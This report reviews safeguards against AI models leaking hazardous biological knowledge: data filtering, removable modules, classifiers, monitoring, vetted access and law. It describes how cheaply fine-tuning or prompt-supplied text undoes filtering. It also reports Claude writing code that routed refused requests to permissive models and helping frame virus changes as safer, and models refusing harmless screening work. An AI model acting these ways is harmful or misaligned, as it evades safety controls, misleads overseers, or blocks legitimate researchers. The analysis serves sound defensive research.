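For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens caused a slowdown by a factor of about 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing documents. The model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. The difference in ability is smaller than the difference in computing, because each further improvement in prediction takes much more computing than the last. Still, the model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One filtered model began an answer with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The filtered models became slightly worse at biology but not noticeably worse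 at unrelated subjects.

Filtering depends on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately added errors to the labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more tokens, including doubtful ones, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything else.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model that lacks the knowledge can still recognise questions it should refuse. They trained their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with blank markers declined about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, and hardly any ordinary ones, though it may only have needed to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The model trained on filtered documents did much worse, declining ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

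### Why filtering has more effect on larger models

Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and suggests an explanation. A small model is still learning grammar and common words, which it can pick up from almost any text. It would learn little virology even if the training data included virology papers, so removing them makes little difference. A larger model has already learned the basics, so more of its improvement on virology papers comes from learning virology, which a filtered model mostly can't do.

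A large filtered model can still know more than a small one. Rathi and Radford's filtered models got better at predicting medical text as they grew, though more slowly than the unfiltered ones. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release therefore has to test what it knows, because a wide gap between it and an unfiltered model is not enough evidence that it is safe.

The trend may also stop. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. It might also infer omitted facts from the remaining text, as models sometimes did in the experiments with code-named cities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, along with how to filter out skills such as hacking, which overlap heavily with those needed to defend computers.

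### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering removes knowledge for legitimate users too, and training a second, unfiltered frontier model for them would be extremely expensive. Several groups have therefore tried to train one model with the hazardous knowledge concentrated in a part that the developer can remove.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labelled as hazardous, only the weights in the reserved part change. When it trains on text labelled as safe, that part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text with an uncertain label can change any weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for the public version and can keep an intact copy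 for vetted users.

The researchers used selective gradient masking to try to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. The model needed further training on 92 million tokens of biology text to match an unfiltered one. A model trained on strictly filtered data needed the same amount, while one treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 13 million. However, selective gradient masking required about 5–6% more computing for the model to learn other subjects equally well.

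The method also works better than filtering when some hazardous text is unlabelled. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the weights there too. In a test with English and Spanish children's stories, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. If they had used a filter instead, the model would have kept what it learned from all 144 million tokens.

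Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their 800-million-parameter model had separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. The developer can switch on any combination of modules, depending on who is using the model. One training run produced close equivalents of five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the computing. The researchers haven't tested whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

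Both methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge within models that had already learned it. They used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. They added new experts, trained the model to use them for hazardous text, and then removed them. They used a light version of RMU to clean up hazardous knowledge that remained elsewhere in the model.

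The table shows results for one of their three models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

| Version of the model | WMDP biology score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| With the added experts, for vetted users | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| Added experts removed, no clean-up | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Added experts removed, with clean-up | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| Ordinary further training, then removal | 42.8% | 78.7% |
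| Removal, then ordinary further training | 63.0% | 79.4% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% score because, with RMU alone, the score climbed back to 78.3% after the same training. But the 42.8% applies when the developer does the further training before removing the experts. Someone who downloads the public version can only train it after the removal, and in that order the score rose to 63.0%. The training text was general material that excluded the life sciences, so a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge would presumably recover more.

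The removal also lowered the model's MMLU score more than the abstract suggests. The public version scored 5.2 points below the original model. The abstract reports a change of less than three points because it compares the public version with the version for vetted users. Adding removable experts may still be a good way to serve two groups of users from one closed model. The results are much less reassuring for open weights, because a good deal of hazardous knowledge evidently stays in the rest of the network.

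### Leaving viruses out of protein models

Some biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein language model, for example, trains by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences, like a person filling in missing words in a sentence. Scientists use these models to predict how proteins behave and to design new ones, and developers usually release the weights.

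Filtering has become the preferred safeguard for these models. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3 left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its open version.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other organisations tested how well data filtering works in protein language models (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries.

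The filtered models were worse at filling in viral proteins, and the larger ones were also worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements of viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it.

The effect was uneven. At the largest model size, one virus family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78% of the decline in the model's ability to fill in viral proteins. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions of mutations had got worse. A filter that lowers the average score for viruses may therefore do very little to reduce the model's abilities on the viruses that worry a developer most.

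The researchers then trained the filtered models on the sequences they had removed. This brought average performance on viral proteins back to the level of the unfiltered models and slightly reduced performance on other proteins. The most expensive recovery, for the model with 3 billion parameters, cost between $47 and $79 in computing. That doesn't include the work of finding the sequences, but most of the sequences are in public databases.

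Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences between model sizes could be due to chance. They also measured the models' skill with viral proteins, which is only loosely related to the ability to cause harm. Their finding that recovery costs little is more reliable, because almost any laboratory could still afford it at ten times the estimated cost.

### Do larger models cost more to restore?

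Two studies seem to disagree about how a model's size affects the effort needed to restore knowledge that was kept out during training. Rathi and Radford found that restoring it in larger models took a smaller share of the compute used in pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of pretraining tokens needed grew with model size.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups trained their models:

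share = tokens needed to restore the knowledge / tokens used in pretraining

Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text to train on, as developers normally do, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. Because of this difference, the two groups could report opposite trends even if their models behaved in the same way. Suppose a model ten times as large needs three times as many tokens to recover. As a share of pretraining text, the amount needed falls to 30% of what it was if the larger model also had ten times as much pretraining text, and triples if both models had the same amount.

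There may also be a real difference between text and proteins. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) chose medicine as the subject to remove, as Rathi and Radford did, and counted how many tokens of medical text a filtered model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. They also tested a stronger safeguard. After every 50 steps of pretraining, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. This method, gradient ascent, badly damages finished models, but here the model could repair most of the damage as training continued.

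| Model size (parameters) | Tokens to catch up after filtering alone | Tokens to catch up after filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2,090,000 |

With filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi's larger text models needed slightly fewer tokens to undo the filtering, whereas Maiwald and colleagues' larger protein models needed more. Each token takes more computing in a larger model, so in both studies undoing the filtering took more computing as the models grew. From the smallest text model to the largest, the computing an attacker needed to undo filtering rose about sevenfold, while the computing a developer needed for pretraining rose more than eightyfold.

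Suppression made hazardous knowledge about 20 times harder to restore in the largest model than filtering alone did, and caused only slightly more harm to the model's knowledge of biology. The improvement grew with model size. But restoring the knowledge still took only two million tokens of training text, about as much as 15 novels. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assumed, training a model of this size on that much text would cost a few cents.

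That figure understates how hard it would be to recover the knowledge needed for a real weapon. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical text as well as a small unfiltered model, which is much easier than giving expert advice. They also found that the suppressed model still answered medical questions worse than the model with filtering alone, even after much more training.

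### How durable is filtering?

O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as state of the art in tamper resistance, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is "not durable" against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data. Both are right, because O'Brien's team compares filtering with other safeguards, while Maiwald's considers the resources an attacker would need to overcome it.

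O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the 300 million tokens they used to attack their models is a small number in absolute terms. It equals about 0.05% of the text used in pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing. They assume that the attack fully restores the missing knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as still resistant at that point, so full recovery might cost more. An attack would have to cost thousands of times more to deter a well-funded group.

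Filtering's advantage over unlearning also depends on the type of filter. For Rathi and Radford's largest model, undoing document filtering took about 1.5 times as many training tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing token filtering took about 13 times as many. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that missing information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery. They also report that the advantage in *Deep Ignorance* can disappear. Developers should therefore treat the published figures as results of particular tests, since some attackers may need less training.

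If computing is this cheap, the main obstacle is getting the right text. O'Brien and colleagues think assembling it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. This is plausible for practical laboratory knowledge that few people have written down, but much less so for viral protein sequences, which anyone can download. Published papers are in between, because they are easy to obtain but a novice may not know which ones matter.

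Filtering therefore protects best against novices, who might also benefit most from a chatbot's basic knowledge. Someone who can select and check the right papers probably needs the model less. With open weights, however, filtering might only delay novices, because one skilled person could restore the knowledge and publish the model for them to download.

For this reason, Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data as well as to the models. Their results offer some support for this, since models generally needed data from a virus family to predict its proteins well. But controls would do little about sequences already public.

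The ease of recovering hazardous knowledge matters much less for a closed model, where filtering, like unlearning, mainly limits what a user can get by tricking the model.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A user can also get around filtering without retraining the model, by giving it the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well on the "open-book" version, in which each question came with the abstract that contained the answer.

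A search tool can have the same effect, because it can retrieve a hazardous paper for the model without the user having to find it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a tool could search without the model, so the model may add little. As with other published knowledge, this argument is stronger for single facts than for help with a whole task.

Other ways of keeping knowledge out of the weights probably have the same weakness. Shilov and colleagues expect it in models trained with selective gradient masking. Maiwald and colleagues raise the same concern about protein models that look up related sequences before making a prediction.

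Circuit breaking can help because it disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, filtered models with circuit breaking were much worse at using the abstracts. The two safeguards complement each other, but no combination the researchers tried withstood both further training and text supplied in the prompt.

For a closed model, this weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep hazardous material in a separate database and let the model consult it only when answering trusted users. A vaccine researcher would get detailed answers, and the developer could withdraw access at any time without retraining the model. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at greater length, so the developer's filters would have more text in which to detect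 misuse.

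## What limits leakage once a model is in use?

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse, filter its conversations, watch accounts for suspicious patterns and limit the riskiest abilities to vetted scientists. These safeguards work best against open requests for help with known weapons, and less well against professional research that could lead to either a medicine or a weapon. They do nothing about an open-weight model on somebody else's computer. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States don't require a developer to report a dangerous answer the way companies must report a personal data breach.

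### Refusals

Trained refusal is a layer of protection built into the model, so it needs no extra computing. It catches requests that look dangerous, but it also stops people who work with dangerous things for good reasons. *BioFirewall* (2026) shows this in an experiment that asked language models to screen biological sequences for hazards, a defensive task. Half the sequences were stand-ins for toxins and half were harmless.

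| Model | Toxin stand-ins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

DeepSeek-v4-flash, a Chinese model, also refused none of the 141 recorded calls. Sonnet 5 refused more than a third of the harmless sequences, so its refusals did not reliably indicate which sequences were dangerous. A laboratory using either of the two stricter models for screening would have had no verdict on about half of its sequences. Because the task is unusual, these rates are weak evidence of how often the models refuse ordinary biology questions.

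### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads a conversation and judges whether it is harmful. It can block an answer that the main model would otherwise give. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow or block.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved this system. The older version judged questions and replies separately. The newer one reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it, because whether a sentence is dangerous can depend on its context. Testers trying to break the older version found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. Against the newer one, they found two in 226,000 attempts. That is about half the rate, though two is too few for a precise comparison.

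The newer classifier also cost about 50% more to run. To save money, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front and sent only the exchanges it found suspicious, about 10%, to a better one. If the better classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the cheap one a third of a unit, then:

average cost = 1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

The first stage can afford to be over-suspicious because it doesn't block anything itself. In the final system it is a "probe", which reuses the main model's internal activity and therefore needs hardly any extra computing:

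score at each token = w · activity + b

The probe learns the numbers w and b from labelled examples, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be harmful. During training, the researchers average the scores over consecutive tokens, so a single alarming word is less likely to make the probe flag a harmless answer.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic without letting it block anyone. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the version Anthropic described in 2025. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found one method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions, but this doesn't rule out methods that worked on some of them. Experts outside the testing programme had also broken an intermediate version, with considerable effort.

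Even if a classifier flags only 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, ten of them truly dangerous, and the classifier catches nine of those. It flags 5,000 exchanges in total, so 99.8% of its alarms are false. The false alarms can also affect some users more than others. If one exchange in 100 concerns biology and all the alarms are in that group, biologists lose 5% of their exchanges.

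For Fable 5, Anthropic accepted far more false alarms. When the classifier fires, the system passes the request to a weaker model, Opus 5, so the user still gets an answer. In August 2026, about two months after the model's release, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 in its tests. People can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms or laboratory results with much less interruption. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic admits that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

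Anthropic also blocks some questions that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release for everyone by weeks or months. Releasing it sooner was a reasonable choice for most users, but the burden fell on people whose work overlaps with an attacker's, as expected from the mathematics of withholding replies.

### Watching accounts over time

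Account monitoring can detect when someone asks for two halves of a method in separate conversations, which a classifier that reads only one conversation would miss. It can also reveal stolen login details or a single account shared by dozens of strangers. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, the company may warn users it suspects of breaking the rules, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts.

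Monitoring usually works after the model has answered, so it can stop the next answer, but the user keeps the previous ones. It can also expose large-scale copying, in which someone trains another model on the first model's answers. Such copying matters more for hazardous knowledge than the public accusations had suggested, because Anthropic found in its own experiments that the second model can become more capable in biology or hacking even if the answers contain little about either subject.

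Monitoring for misuse reduces the privacy of honest users. Many hospitals, banks and law firms want "zero data retention", under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations and so has little to search for patterns of misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes keeping the records needed to detect misuse on cloud storage that the customer controls. The company worked out this compromise with more than 100 customers. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from late 2026 and let eligible customers keep zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime, so there is little experience yet of how well it works.

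### Five cases from Anthropic's files

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic believes that no company had previously shared such evidence. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, and it does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

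The first case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. Such work might lead to better vaccines. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, Anthropic investigated and found an unauthorised platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

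Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks behind them, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days. The platform began using more permissive models from other developers for biology requests that Claude would refuse. Claude had largely written the code for this, because the operator had presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude later helped edit papers from the chikungunya project that described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function, which made the changes look safer.

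In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. This research could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also create a dangerous strain. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. Anthropic's own estimate is that these models gave mostly clerical help, which fits what the company knew of their abilities.

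In the third case, an account that secretly served more than a dozen customers used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, in about an hour. The application was about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The applicants proposed to delete a gene and confirm that this weakened the virus in mice. The classifiers allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, but knowing what the gene does would also help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen its effect.

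The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher built a collection of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, and said the aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. Some of the molecules acted on targets involved in paralysis. A second researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports. The request could suggest a weapons project, but scientists also hide details to stop rivals from publishing first.

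Anthropic's classifiers let most of the toxin work proceed, as the company had intended. It had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons capable of mass killing, and the users were specialists studying new molecules. Anthropic closed the accounts in May because, it said, the users had evaded its regional restrictions. That was much easier to establish than what they meant to do with a toxin.

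Even a truthful statement of intent might not have settled the matter. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An employee of such a programme could sincerely say that the work was harmless. The clues in these cases came from context, such as the military institute in the first one, which a classifier would usually lack when reading a technical question.

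Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they aren't a sample of ordinary misuse, and outsiders can't examine the conversations. Anthropic also ran a wider search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These findings are good evidence that specialists with possible military links want to use American models and will go to some trouble to do so, but they are not evidence that Claude has helped anyone make a weapon.

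### Access for vetted scientists

Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. These programmes check the person or institution in advance, so access doesn't depend on inferring intent from each question. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals less restrictive safeguards on several models, and the company offers *Claude Mythos 5.2* only to vetted organisations.

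OpenAI has a similar arrangement with two levels. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to describe themselves and their intended uses to get wider access to its main models. Organisations apply separately for its most capable biology model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced that model in April for selected customers, and eligible organisations worldwide have had access since September. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), they must do legitimate research, work to improve human health, and maintain strong security and governance.

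OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Vetting eases that friction for a large drug company with a compliance department, but a retired virologist, or a small laboratory in a country the developer doesn't serve, may have no realistic way to qualify. An institution's good reputation also doesn't guarantee that its staff can be trusted. Anthropic described the bird flu researcher as working in a credible institutional setting.

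Exempting people from a model's safety filters can go wrong, as it did with Anthropic's contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports on a risk assessment that the company published in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who rated and tested Claude's answers could use it without the biological filters. Outside firms had hired them, and many of those firms had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated kind of attacker Anthropic worries about. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that reviewers would have checked.

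Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the 133 million exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and contractors doing safety tests had produced 378. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful were potentially dual-use. This is only partly reassuring, because staff read few transcripts that Sonnet 5 hadn't flagged. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely, and it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

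### Why open weights escape all of this

Every safeguard except trained refusal runs on the developer's computers, and further training can cheaply remove the refusals from an open-weight model. A developer may publish a classifier alongside the model, but users don't have to run it. Vetting some users is pointless if everyone else has the same model file. The developer also cannot recall the file, because a private copy keeps working without a licence key, an update or a connection to the developer.

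Supporters of open release can point out that most research on hazardous knowledge in models has relied on open weights. Researchers studying memorisation needed the exact probabilities that models gave to each word, and those studying unlearning had to alter the weights and then try to bring the knowledge back. An ordinary chatbot doesn't allow either. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's safety claims without its permission. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines, which avoids the conflict between monitoring and patients' privacy. A scientist whom Anthropic or OpenAI has turned down can still use an open model.

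The main argument against releasing a model is that release is permanent. The developer has to judge the danger beforehand, using tests that give only a lower bound on what the model knows and laboratory trials that lag behind the models.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should measure marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds to what people could already do with the internet and other tools. That year, the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence. Both positions were sensible for the models of the time. Since then, open-weight models have scored more than twice as high as expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge.

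Marginal risk is still the right thing to assess, although it lets each developer justify a release by pointing to the last one. Once one open model can explain a dangerous method, a second that explains it equally well adds almost nothing. If every model is only slightly better than its predecessor, the total risk can rise a long way without any single release looking reckless. The case for withholding weights is therefore strongest when a model clearly exceeds everything already available in a dangerous subject. Filtering the training data might let its developer publish a version that is weaker only in that subject, though someone who has the missing text could easily undo the protection.

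### Controls outside the model

Some controls work regardless of which model a person uses, such as restricting the data used to train biological models. Axios reports that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data. Such a scheme could work like the biosafety levels that laboratories use for microbes. Nearly all data would stay public, and researchers would need approval only for the small part that would teach a model the most about, for example, what makes a virus spread between people.

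Experiments with protein models suggest that restricting virus data to approved institutions would limit what future open-weight models can learn, but scientists elsewhere would find it harder to study those viruses. The restriction makes most sense for new, unpublished measurements.

Another control applies when an attacker tries to turn knowledge into a physical organism. Many biologists order DNA from companies that make it to a given sequence. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. If a sequence matches, an employee can ask what the DNA is for before the company ships it. Screening may delay an honest virologist's order, but it may also stop an attacker, whether the instructions came from Claude, an open-weight model or a library book.

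DNA screening does not protect against chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and it is only as effective as the least careful supplier. Many companies screen voluntarily. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, but the officials missed the deadline. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still listed DNA screening and the federal rules on risky research among the gaps in American protection in September 2026.

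### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but not from these. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and requires every signatory to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules.

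California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These risks include expert-level help with weapons that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These laws also contain reporting duties, but the triggers differ from those for personal data.

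| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Is a dangerous answer enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A personal data breach | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, as the code of practice applies it | Serious incidents, such as deaths, and serious security breaches, such as stolen weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | No |
| California's act | Harm from a catastrophic risk, weight theft or loss of control that injures someone, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No |
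| New York's act, from 2027 | Safety incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | Probably not |

In California, as in the EU, an answer that nobody has acted on is not a reportable incident. California also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion covers a textbook formula, but it is less clear how a court would treat an answer that combines published facts into advice on one person's failed experiment.

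The European code comes closest to requiring developers to report leakage. A developer that signs it must update the safety report it gives to the EU's AI Office if it has good reason to believe its original case for the model's safety no longer holds. Discovering that filters had been off for eleven months might well qualify. But the update goes to a regulator, and the code doesn't require the developer to log or report individual answers.

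American law leaves most decisions about blocking weapons of mass destruction to AI companies. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligent AI, complained to Common Dreams about this reliance on voluntary action. California can penalise a developer for ignoring its own framework, but the developer writes the framework and may change it. In 2026, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons from models that could "significantly help" an attacker to those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

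A law modelled on data-breach notices would be hard to apply to individual answers because they have no identifiable victims. Legislators could more easily require companies to report safeguard failures, because a company can establish that a filter was off, for how long, and for how many users. Anthropic disclosed all three in the case of its contractors, partly because it hoped other developers would look for the same gap.
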